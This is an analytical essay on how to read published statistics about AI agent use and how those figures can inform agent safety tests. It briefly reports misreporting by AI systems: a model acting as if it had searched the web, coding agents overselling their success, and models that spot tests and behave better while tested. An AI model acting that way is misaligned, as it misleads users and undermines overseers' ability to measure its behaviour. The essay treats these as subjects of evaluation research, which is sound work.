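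False positives inflate the rates of common labels by a much smaller proportion. If half of all tool calls truly had some property, a false-positive rate of 0.5% would add only a quarter of a percentage point to the measured rate. The published rates of rare, dangerous actions therefore need the most checking.

To be reasonably sure that the false-positive rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic's staff would have to check about 3,000 reversible calls and find no false alarms. Reading a few hundred of the flagged calls would be easier. If 38% of them were irreversible, correctly flagged calls would make up about 0.3% of all calls, and dividing by the sensitivity of 90% would give the same 0.34%. Anthropic could publish the percentage of flagged calls that were irreversible without revealing anything about a customer.

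A single correction for false alarms can still be wrong for particular kinds of work, because false alarms tend to cluster. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged résumés, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. An agent study could have the same problem with security tests and simulated transactions. Its corrected total might be about right while its figure for security work remained far too high.

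### How outsiders ran their own studies

In the spring of 2026, three outside groups used Anthropic Insights for their own research:

| Group | Subject | Sample | Conversations in redacted or removed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University, Social and Language Technologies Lab | How people and Claude share work | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 4.28% |
| University of Oxford, Human Information Processing Lab | How people feel while using Claude | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.85% |
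| METR | Time saved by coding agents | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | 2.96% |

Each team of researchers chose its research questions and wrote the questions that Claude would answer about each conversation. Anthropic's staff helped with the wording, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version. Anthropic then drew the sample, ran and paid for the analysis, and read every group description before sharing the results. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results and write a first draft.

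Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It asked for some corrections to how the drafts described the tool, but the researchers were free to publish findings it disliked. Anthropic has also released the exact outputs the three groups received, so anyone can reanalyse them.

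The redactions affected less than 5% of conversations in each study. This figure excludes one Oxford question, which Anthropic removed entirely because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups.

Anthropic and the Stanford team describe the redactions differently. Anthropic says it shared most of the groups that described misuse and withheld only details of how people got around its safeguards. The Stanford team's paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), says Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies, which would leave much less misuse in the data. But the paper's fixed-category counts cover 249,834 conversations, close to the 250,000 Anthropic says it drew, which fits Anthropic's account somewhat better.

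Redacting 3% or 4% of the data hardly affects a finding that covers half of all conversations. But that percentage is several times the share of tool calls that Anthropic judged irreversible, so the redaction could easily remove most examples of a rare and dangerous use.

#### Rehearsing on the wrong conversations

Each new set of results from Claude users' conversations needed a privacy review, so the outside researchers could not keep rewording their questions and rerunning them. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose text they could read. Anthropic (2026) says that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

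The Stanford team's tests were also very small. For each question, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude's. Claude's labels were 56% accurate with the first versions of the questions. The team then reworded the questions until Claude got every label right on the same conversations. Even on fresh conversations, ten correct labels out of ten would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 74%, and testing on the conversations used for tuning gives weaker evidence.

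The team also ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to check that the answers varied. The answers did vary, but a classifier that chose labels at random would also have scored nearly perfectly on this check.

WildChat is probably an even worse practice dataset for METR, because it contains conversations with chatbots, not coding agents. SWE-chat, the public collection of coding sessions, would suit later studies better because researchers could compare Claude's answers with what the agent did.

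Researchers who can read the original text can check automated labels against it. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR's separate study of its own staff, the researcher spot-checked 100 messages that the software had marked as typed by a person and found no obvious mistakes. This limits the error rate among such messages to about 3%, at least for the one user whose messages were checked. In the pilot, METR could not run this simple test on Claude users' conversations.

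#### The privacy test

Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London the pilot's results and a description of the privacy harms it wanted to prevent. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. It could not identify any users, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the project. Anthropic does not count this as a breach of privacy, since the project has many unrelated users.

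Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that the Imperial test does not rule out a more capable attacker. They base this on their own experiments with artificial medical chats on a local copy of the tool. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain.

Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies, so that even a widely used tool would be hard to recognize. This would also make less common uses of agents harder to study. If the minimum rose tenfold, a use would have to be ten times as common to appear in a sample of the same size. Neither the Imperial test nor the dispute over it concerns whether the labels are accurate.

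### What the pilot has found so far

The Stanford team published its paper in November 2026. On December 2, Anthropic's page about the pilot still listed the METR and Oxford papers as unfinished, and only their early results were available.

METR's preliminary finding that newer models save people more time comes from comparing Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI to how long people actually took. Those estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, but like the Codex estimates of task length, they could still be too high overall or rise as transcripts get longer.

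The Oxford team found that people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. But Claude judged both its own behaviour and the user's reaction from the same conversation, and the published accuracy figures don't cover judgements about behaviour and feelings. Claude might judge a user to be happier just because its own replies sounded friendly.

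The Stanford team found that the person led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations, while Claude did the work with little or no human input in 18%. The January Economic Index counted 45% of Claude.ai conversations as automation. The samples are about six months apart, but a change in behaviour is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The categories probably measure different things. If someone gives detailed instructions and accepts the first answer, the Index would count the conversation as automation, but Claude could reasonably say that the person led.

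The Stanford results also vary plausibly by task. Claude worked with little or no human input in 59% of conversations about creating slides, but only 5% of those about personal medical guidance. A difference that large is probably real even if the labels are imprecise.

### Consequential tasks and low-risk actions

According to Anthropic, the Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations. That seems hard to reconcile with the February finding that under 1% of agents' tool calls were irreversible.

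Part of the gap comes from the denominator. Shao and colleagues report that 56% of the conversations they could assess were consequential or high-stakes. That percentage excludes the 34% of all conversations that had no task with clear stakes, such as casual chat or simple questions. Consequential or high-stakes conversations therefore made up about 37% of the total (56% of 66%).

The two studies also measure different things. Shao and colleagues asked what would happen if the outcome of a whole task were wrong. They counted a task as consequential if it affects people outside the organization, is hard to undo or has a large internal impact. One example is a client email that needs careful wording. In February, Anthropic asked whether a single action by an agent could be undone.

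Suppose a shop owner has to tell customers that a heater they bought may catch fire. In a chat, Claude writes the notice and the owner sends it, so the task is consequential but Claude has taken no irreversible action. An agent given the same job might make 40 tool calls, 39 to look up orders, find addresses and prepare the notice, and one to send it. Only 2.5% of its actions would be irreversible, even though the whole job is consequential.

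A low rate of irreversible actions is compatible with a lot of important work, and the published figures could even come from the same mix of work. If 37% of agent jobs were consequential, each of those included exactly one irreversible call, and the average job took 46 calls, then 0.8% of all calls would be irreversible. The call counts are invented, and the real populations differ because the Stanford data come from consumer chats and the February data from API customers.

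The Stanford figure doesn't show how much consequential work people give to agents, because the study excludes Claude Code and Cowork, and in a chat the person usually still has to carry out the decision. Users also seem to take more care when the stakes are higher. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for the least serious tasks and 12.4 for the most serious.

### How much independence does the pilot add?

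A company that publishes its own usage data chooses the questions, dates, categories and which results to publish. It can leave a misleading impression without falsifying anything, for example by studying safeguards and not failures, or by publishing a figure only for the year in which it improved. It may also withhold data for ordinary commercial reasons. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competitors can learn about a company's customers from its usage data.

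The pilot weakens this concern because outsiders chose what to ask and could publish the answers. Anthropic believes this is the first time that outside researchers have run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. For example, Anthropic's summary left out the denominator in the claim about consequential tasks, but readers can correct it because the Stanford team published its own account.

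Anthropic still controlled most of the process. It picked three groups it already knew, drew the samples, ran the tool and had the final say over which results to share. The classifier was also Anthropic's own model, so the Oxford study used Claude to evaluate Claude.

The August guidance helps Anthropic as well as readers, because it gives people a reason to discount unflattering findings about Claude. I still think the warning is sound, because the instructions that favour harmful-sounding names were public two years earlier. But it leaves the public without a good measure of how often Claude behaves badly, and only Anthropic can check the labels against the original conversations.

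Outsiders can do more to test the labelling method. Tamkin and colleagues published the tool's main instructions, and Shao and colleagues published theirs. Anyone with access to Claude could run similar questions on SWE-chat, label a sample by hand and estimate the sensitivity and false-positive rate. Those rates might not apply exactly to private sessions, but they would be better than the hypothetical ones used above.

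Anthropic says the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, and has not decided how far to expand it. Access to more kinds of data would matter more than more studies like these. None of the three samples included API, Team or Enterprise customers, so no outside group has yet been able to check Anthropic's figures on the risks of agents that businesses build.

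## How quickly do the figures go out of date?

A figure on agent use can be correct for the weeks it covers but misleading by the time someone quotes it. The published number can change because different people use the product, they use it for different things, use varies with the time of year, or the publisher measures it differently. Readers can't tell from the number alone which of these caused a change.

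### New users and new products

Johnston and colleagues found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. Even if every January user stayed, they made up less than a fifth of the June users. An accurate figure from January is therefore weak evidence about most of the people using Codex in June.

The newcomers also differed from earlier users. Codex began in April 2025 as a command-line tool, which suits programmers but puts off nearly everyone else. Non-developers have since been the fastest-growing group of users. The paper's growth chart marks three product changes: a Mac app, released together with access for people on the Free and Go plans; a Windows app; and an update for knowledge work. Johnston and colleagues don't estimate how much growth each change caused, and the models were improving over the same months.

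The arrival of free users also affects comparisons over time. People on the Free and Go plans apparently couldn't use Codex until the Mac app came out. Eight-hour requests among individual users rose between December and May, but the December figure seems to cover only paying subscribers, while the May figure also includes people using Codex for free. If free users ask for smaller jobs, the rise among subscribers was steeper than the published rise.

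Habits changed quickly too. For the average engineer in an organizational account, Codex's share of output tokens grew about fivefold between the start of the year and June. The share of weekly Codex users who used skills rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11, so a month-old figure would have been about six percentage points too low.

Preinstalled skills probably explain some of the growth in skill use. Codex comes with a few, including one for generating images, so a person can use a skill without knowing it. But Johnston and colleagues found that the growth came especially from plugins, which bundle skills with connections to other software, and from custom skills, which OpenAI does not distribute.

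### Changing tasks

For its study of coding expertise, Anthropic assigned each Claude Code session to one kind of work. The mix changed a good deal in seven months:

| Kind of work | October 2025 | April 2026 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% | 26% |
| Operating software, such as deploying and monitoring it | 14% | 21% | 17% |
| Writing and data analysis | About 10% | About 20% | 13% |

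A reader who wants one number will probably take it from the last column, but for fixing code that number was already seven points too high by April. Extending the trend doesn't solve this, because a straight line through the October and April figures would put the figure for fixing code at almost zero by December 2026.

Anthropic describes a shift towards using Claude Code for whole jobs. Better models may also leave fewer bugs. A third possibility is that the labels hide some debugging, because each session gets only one. If people now build something and debug it in the same session, the debugging is counted as "building".

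The ten most common tasks made up 21% of Claude.ai conversations in January 2025, 24% in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026, according to The Decoder. Anthropic reports that nearly all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, so the drop does not mean that people had found many new uses.

Coding moved to the API, and the mix of uses also changed. Personal use grew by seven percentage points to reach 42%, with more questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance. Coursework shrank by the same amount, and its share in February was 12%. Work use hardly changed, going from 46% to 45%.

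Changes in tasks are hard to separate from changes in users and products because they tend to happen at the same time. Anthropic noted in its September 2025 edition that use of Claude.ai had changed over eight months, while the models improved, the product gained features and the range of users broadened.

### Weekends, holidays and deadlines

In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. A seven-day sample captures this weekly cycle, but a one-day figure does not. For example, the median of 2.5 hours of Codex running time among OpenAI staff is for Thursday, June 11.

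A seven-day sample is too short to represent the rest of the year. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and then dropped sharply. If the other five days of that week had been like May, a sample of the whole week would have found tax requests three times as common as a sample from May. Neither sample would give a good estimate for the year.

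Before June, three editions of the Index included API data, sampled from August 4 to 11, 2025, November 13 to 20, 2025, and February 5 to 12, 2026. None of these periods included the end of a month, when many accounts departments close their books, so an agent that reconciled accounts once a month could have been missing from all three samples.

The February week was unusual in other ways. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 that week, and PPC Land reports that Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising brought in many first-time users. Students in several countries were on holiday.

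The holidays explain only part of the fall in coursework. PPC Land reports a drop of 12 percentage points in countries where students were on break and 5 points where they were in term. If coursework would have fallen by 5 points in both groups without the holidays, the holidays account for about 2 points of the overall 7-point drop. The other 5 points must have another cause, such as the casual users who were signing up at the time.

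### Breaks in the Economic Index series

The June edition replaced the seven-day samples with continuous sampling, added a classifier for the type of output, and reported chat and Cowork together. Anthropic made these changes because more and more of its users were running long agent tasks, which chat transcripts no longer described well. The new method suits agents better, but its results are harder to compare with earlier editions.

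Personal use, for example, was 42% on Claude.ai in February, in a sample that included a weekend. The June edition gives 35% for weekdays. If every day had the same number of conversations, the June figures would average about 39% over a week, a fall of 3 points rather than 7. Adding Cowork, a product for office work, to the June sample could account for some or all of those 3 points.

The model that assigns the labels can change too. Suppose 1% of tool calls are irreversible in each of two years, and the model catches 90% of them both times. In the first year it also mislabels 0.5% of the other calls as irreversible, and in the second year a better model mislabels only 0.2%. The published rate would fall from 1.4% to 1.1%, and agents would seem about a fifth less likely to take irreversible actions.

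A publisher can measure this effect by running the old and new classifiers on the same records before they are deleted, which can happen within 30 days for consumers who don't allow training on their data. The coding expertise study largely avoids the problem because Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled sessions from all seven months. But transcripts from newer agents may be longer or better organized, which could change how the same classifier judges them.

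These are the comparisons that readers are most likely to want:

| Comparison | Is it safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common tasks on Claude.ai, November 2025 and February 2026 | Mostly, for large changes | The samples are alike, but holidays and new users affect the result |
| Automation in API traffic, November 2025 and February 2026 | No | Claude Code, which splits jobs into many small requests, had become a large share of the sample |
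| Personal use, February and spring 2026 | Only roughly | The June edition adds Cowork and samples every day |
| Types of output, before and after June 2026 | No | The June edition introduced the classifier |
| April and May 2026, within the June edition | Yes, apart from deadlines and holidays | The sampling and labels are the same |
| Kinds of work in Claude Code, October 2025 to April 2026 | Mostly | One model labelled every month, but the users changed |

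Small changes in the figures may not reflect real changes in use, even when the samples are similar. Claude's average autonomy score on Claude.ai rose from 3.38 to 3.41 out of 5 between November and February. With a million conversations in the February sample, the rise is statistically significant, but a slight change in how the classifier scores conversations could have caused it.

### When the mix of users changes

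Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without asking in about 40% of sessions, and new users in about 20%. If new users' share of all sessions grew from 30% to 60%, the overall rate would fall from 34% to 28%, even if nobody changed how they worked. A reader could easily mistake that drop for a decline in trust in agents.

A changing mix can also hide a real change. If both groups start to auto-approve more often while newcomers arrive, the overall rate may not move at all:

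| Situation | Experienced users' rate | New users' rate | New users' share of sessions | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 20% | 30% | 34% |
| Only the mix changes | 40% | 20% | 60% | 28% |
| Mix and behaviour change | 46% | 26% | 60% | 34% |

The overall rate is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of sessions times its own rate. A change in it therefore has two parts:

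change in overall rate = sum of (change in share × average rate) + sum of (average share × change in rate)

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of behaviour. Each average is the midpoint of a group's earlier and later values. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955.

Between the first and last rows of the table, new users' share rises by 30 points and experienced users' share falls by 30 points. New users' average rate is 23%, 20 points below experienced users' 43%, so this shift lowers the overall rate by 6 points (30% of 20). Each group's own rate rises by 6 points, which offsets the fall and leaves the overall rate unchanged.

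With only two groups of users, a change in the mix shifts the overall rate by the change in one group's share times the gap between the groups' average rates. This can test whether a change in users could explain a trend, such as the 14-point fall in the share of sessions spent fixing code. Anthropic found that managers, salespeople and legal staff were the fastest-growing users outside software, and they may do less debugging than programmers. But even if people outside software had a rate of fixing code 30 percentage points lower, their share of sessions would have to rise by 47 points to produce the whole fall. A shift that large in seven months is unlikely, so occupation is probably not the main cause.

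Another way to check is to report results within each group. The estimated value of the average Claude Code session, which Anthropic based on prices for freelance work, rose by 27% from October to April. The value also rose within kinds of work, by about 43% for building, 34% for operating software and 32% for fixing code, so a move from cheaper to more expensive kinds of work can't be the only explanation. A change in who was doing each kind could still have contributed.

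An influx of new users could make chat look more automated and Claude Code look less so. According to PPC Land, newer Claude.ai users give directive instructions 8.7 percentage points more often than established users, and their conversations succeed 6.4 points less often. If newer users' share of conversations rose by 10 points, directive use would rise by about 0.9 points and success would fall by about 0.6.

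The decomposition can be misleading when users move between groups. Suppose all the new users in the first row of the table gain enough experience to join the experienced group but keep their old habits. The experienced group's rate falls from 40% to 34%, and the formula counts this as a change in behaviour. Johnston and colleagues let users' account types vary over time, so a programmer who switches from a personal plan to an employer's plan likewise moves from one series to the other.

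Following people who signed up in the same month avoids mixing old and new users, but the group still changes as some people quit. Comparing only people who were active in both periods avoids this too. Because that comparison excludes newcomers, it can show whether established users changed but not what agent use looks like now.

### Dating a figure

The date on a report is a poor guide to the age of its figures. For a figure that pools several months, the middle of the period is a better guide than the end:

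| Study | Data | Published | Delay from the end of the data | Delay from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, September | August 4–11, 2025 | September 15, 2025 | 5 weeks | 5½ weeks |
| Economic Index, January | November 13–20, 2025 | January 15, 2026 | 8 weeks | 8½ weeks |
| Economic Index, March | February 5–12, 2026 | March 24, 2026 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Economic Index, June | April and May 2026 | June 26, 2026 | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
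| Coding expertise study | October 2025 to April 2026 | June 16, 2026 | 7 weeks | 22 weeks |

The Codex study appeared less than three weeks after its data ended. At the other extreme, the coding expertise study reports seven-month averages centred on mid-January, which were about five months old when Anthropic published them. For that study, the April figures are the better choice wherever Anthropic gives them.

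An eight-week delay between collecting data and publishing it can leave figures out of date. Anthropic collected the data for the January edition just before it released Opus 4.5, and it launched Cowork three days before publishing the results. The newest figures available that month therefore covered neither Claude's latest model nor its agent for office work.

Figures from inside Anthropic give some idea of what has changed since the spring. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents there worked more hours than employees for the first time in March 2026, counting both the agents that employees direct and those that run on their own. The six-to-one ratio that Wilmers and colleagues reported for employee-directed agents came only five months later. Setting up and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

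Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports an even faster change. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Because this is a threshold, a modest improvement could move a lot of work across it at once. Other employers have probably changed more slowly, but a figure from spring 2026 is still a doubtful guide to agent use at the end of the year.

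Differences between groups may stay accurate longer than the figures for each group. In Claude Code, verified success rates rose between October and April both for people in software occupations and for everyone else, but the five-point gap between them did not change.

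## How far can these figures guide the design of agent tests?

A safety test gives an agent tasks in a controlled setting and records how often it does something harmful, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep. The result is evidence about how agents behave in real use only if the test resembles that use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not reliably predict how AI systems behave in practice. Designers can use usage figures to make tests more realistic, but the figures describe some features of real use much better than others.

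### How existing tests compare with real use

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. Most of the tasks fell under computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Only 1.4% fell under management, although 88% of management work is digital. However, the distribution of employment is a doubtful target for tests of today's agents, because their actual use is also concentrated in software.

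*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks more directly with actual use, drawing on 76,155 sessions in which employees of one organization used the agent OpenClaw. On a scale from 0 (the same mix of tasks) to 1 (no overlap), SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public code projects, scored 0.615, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, scored 0.905. These scores measure distance from one employer's work, so a benchmark with a high score may still be realistic for other users.

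Even coding benchmarks differ from how people use coding agents. For *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) collected 4,782 sessions from JetBrains programming tools. Bug fixes and new features made up about 45% of users' messages, compared with 93.8% of the tasks in the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Users also asked the agent to explain code, plan changes and review work. Three other public collections, including SWE-chat, had visibly different mixes of requests. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone and that each should specify the use it represents.

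### Which features the figures can inform

| Feature of the test | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length of turns | Usable for interactive coding | Medians of 20 to 45 seconds in separate sets of records, with a few turns lasting most of an hour or longer |
| Actions per prompt | Usable for interactive coding | Averages of about 9 to 11 in several sets of records |
| Mix of tasks | Usable as a range | Software is nearly 50% of Anthropic's API tool calls but under 16% of Cowork sessions |
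| How often a person intervenes | Usable as a range | Users interrupt 4.5% to 9% of turns, but studies disagree on how often the agent asks a question |
| Permission settings | Usable as a range | Full auto-approve in about 20% to over 40% of Claude Code sessions, depending on experience, with no comparable figure for most products |
| State of files and accounts | Unsupported | Usage figures do not describe what the agent could have opened or changed |
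| Accumulated history | Unsupported | Most studies treat each session separately |
| Organizational rules | Unsupported | Some figures show that companies give agents custom instructions, but not what these require |
| What happens after the session | Unsupported | Records usually stop at the last message, although some show whether users kept the code |

The first two rows are results of an agent's work, so a tester can't set them directly. They are more useful as a check on the test. If an agent averages three actions per prompt in a test and ten in real use, the test tasks are probably too small. Time limits also affect what a test covers. Lv and colleagues stop each run after ten minutes, which is enough for most turns but cuts off the longest stretches of work without a new instruction.

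Running every task both with and without auto-approve is better than choosing one setting or an average. The published figures mostly describe each feature separately, so they don't show which features occur together. If 10% of turns were long and 40% were auto-approved, the share that were both could be anywhere from zero to 10%. A tester who assumed the two were unrelated would use 4%, which could be far too low if people tend to auto-approve long turns.

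The last four rows matter a great deal for safety. Deleting a folder called "old" may be harmless on a new test machine and disastrous on one that holds the only copy of a company's accounts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists other things that public benchmarks can omit, including private dependencies, abandoned attempts and changes whose value appears only weeks later.

### Building tests from recorded sessions

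Some researchers get around these gaps by turning real sessions into test tasks, as in RealClawBench. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) builds Harvest from the records of a coding assistant at Meta, and *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from general coding traffic.

| Benchmark | Source | Tasks kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Single-prompt sessions at Meta | 132 | Five models solved 42.9% to 58.2% |
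| RealClawBench | 76,155 OpenClaw sessions | 281 | The best of 14 models solved 65.8% |
| Trace2Eval | 14,603 coding sessions | 129 | First attempts scored 77% to 92% of the maximum for quality |

All three measure how well agents do the work, not how safely they do it, but a safety test could use the same methods.

Restoring the original conditions is difficult. Shi and colleagues had AI agents rebuild each user's files from what the session showed, filling gaps by inference or from public sources. They repeated the original tool calls and compared the results with the recorded ones. The average match was 0.92 out of 1, and 82.6% of the rebuilt workspaces passed review, though some lacked essential files. A good match shows that the original agent's actions work in the rebuilt setting, but a different agent might open a folder that the first one never opened, and the comparison doesn't test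 what it would find there. An unsafe action may well be one that the first agent didn't take.

Some of the conditions in which developers originally worked at Meta can't be recreated, because programming tools expire after 30 to 365 days and search services cover mainly the latest version of the code. Jha and colleagues therefore take the current code and undo the one change that the developer accepted. This works only while later changes don't conflict with undoing it, so they have to keep replacing tasks.

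Filtering also removes some of the sessions a safety tester would most want. Lv and colleagues say their process is more likely to drop or simplify tasks that depend on private services, credentials or unstable outside resources, and agents can do a lot of damage in those tasks. The final 281 tasks closely match the original sessions in task type, number of user turns, tools available and tool calls, but none of these measures shows whether the agent had access to anything valuable.

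Other projects change only the conversation. *RealSWE* (2026) rewrites benchmark requests in the casual, imperative style common among SWE-chat users, while *SWE-Together* (2026) turns donated sessions into tasks with a simulated user. When Slinko and colleagues split 700 detailed SWE-Bench Pro requests into several messages, the cost of running the agents roughly doubled, but their success rates showed no consistent change. A more realistic conversation may change some results and not others, and it could affect safety.

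### Weighting the results

Suppose a tester runs an agent on three kinds of task and records the share of runs in which it takes an unsafe action. The tester then weights the results by how common each kind is in real use:

| Kind of task | Unsafe runs | Share of tool calls | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code | 1% | 50% | 20% |
| Preparing office documents | 3% | 40% | 50% |
| Changing customer accounts | 8% | 10% | 30% |

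The overall rate is 2.5% when weighted by tool calls (0.5 + 1.2 + 0.8) and 4.1% when weighted by sessions (0.2 + 1.5 + 2.4). Both sets of weights could describe the same work if a coding session had 7.5 times as many tool calls as a customer-account session.

Session weights suit this test better, because each run represents a whole job. A tester who has only tool-call weights, such as those from Anthropic's API sample, has to guess the session mix, perhaps from another product. That tester should report the range 2.5% to 4.1% instead of a single number.

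That range reflects only the choice of weights. With 300 runs of each kind, sampling error adds about 1 percentage point either way to the lower figure and 1.4 points to the higher one. Including it widens the range to about 1.5% to 5.5%.

The choice can also change which agent looks safer. Suppose a second agent has unsafe rates of 2%, 3% and 4% on the same three kinds of task. Its overall rate is 2.6% weighted by tool calls and 3.1% weighted by sessions, so it looks slightly worse than the first agent on one measure and clearly better on the other. Publishing the rate for each kind of task lets readers apply weights that fit their own use.

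### Why weights can't repair unrealistic tasks

Reweighting changes how much each kind of task counts, but not the rate measured within it. Suppose the customer accounts in the test were nearly empty, and the agent would act unsafely in 16% of jobs with real accounts, rather than the 8% measured in the test. The session-weighted rate should then be 6.5%, not 4.1%. No set of weights can correct this in general, because the test never measured how the agent behaves with real accounts.

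In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a method at OpenAI for predicting how often a new model will misbehave, using real ChatGPT conversations. They kept each conversation up to a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared these predicted rates with the rates in real use.

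For misbehaviours whose rates changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. Among those involving disallowed content, where it could be compared with a test made of prompts that had caused trouble before, the method was right 92% of the time and the test 54%. The method predicted exact rates less well, and for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.

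The largest error was in predicting how often a model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real settings, which mattered more in that study than differences in the mix of conversations. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

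Unrealistic tasks can also let a model tell that it is being tested. When the same researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests and 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, and weighting by task cannot correct for that either.

For agents, the researchers used a second model to simulate the results of tool calls. At first, a model judging which of two records was real chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance. This is encouraging, but the records came from OpenAI's own employees, and few outside testers could obtain anything similar.

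The review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 40 agent safety benchmarks ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents real damage. That is a good reason to use one, but the review also concludes that the environment's realism biases results.

### Average use or rare, severe cases?

Researchers disagree about whether safety tests should resemble average use. Some want a test to estimate how often things go wrong in practice. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends calibrating test rates against real-world prevalence and adding a safety margin before applying them to real use. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and argued for integrating such tests with real deployments.

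Other tests concentrate on dangerous situations. *OSGuard* (2026) starts with ordinary computer tasks and harmless instructions, then adds hazards to the setting. This produces many more chances to see an agent fail than a sample of average use would. But because the designers chose how often the hazards appear, the failure rate can't tell us how often agents fail in everyday work.

A company needs a test that resembles average use if it wants to predict how many mistakes its support staff will have to fix next month. So does a developer deciding whether a new version is safer than the last for the same customers. They can sometimes compare their test results with records of real use. The AI evaluator Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Baumann and colleagues report that Transluce found agents overselling their success in 1.8%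 of the SWE-chat sessions. If a test of similar work found a rate of 20%, the testers would need a good explanation for the difference.

A bank deciding whether to let an agent make payments needs a test with more payments than a representative sample would contain. If payments make up 0.1% of jobs, a representative test of 1,000 jobs would contain about one. Williams and colleagues give a more extreme example, a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing it.

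Testers also shouldn't leave out a severe hazard just because it barely appears in the published figures, since privacy filters hide some activity and simulated attacks distort the logs.

One test can serve both purposes if its designers include extra rare cases and report those results separately. Lv and colleagues do something similar by setting a minimum number of tasks for rare kinds of task, then offering a score weighted by actual use. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

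Suppose the bank's tester uses 500 of the 1,000 runs for payments and 500 for everything else, and the agent acts unsafely in 10% of payment runs and 1% of the others. If payments are 0.1% of real jobs, the overall unsafe rate is about 1.01% (0.1% of 10% plus 99.9% of 1%). Matching the runs to real use would include only about one payment run, too few to estimate the payment failure rate. With the even split, the tester can estimate that rate to within about 2.6 percentage points, while the margin of error for ordinary work widens only from about 0.6 to 0.9 points.

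The overall rate is still the wrong number for deciding about payments. If payments were really 1% of jobs, the overall rate would rise only to 1.09%, but the number of unsafe payment jobs per million jobs would rise from 100 to 1,000. The bank should multiply the 10% unsafe rate for payments by the number of payments it expects the agent to handle. It can estimate that number better from its own accounts than from any published usage figure.

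Some hazards don't appear in past records because they depend on tools that agents don't yet have. If a new version of an agent can open bank accounts and the old one couldn't, the old version's sessions contain no examples of an agent opening one. Testers have to write those cases themselves, using what they know about how the new tool could fail.
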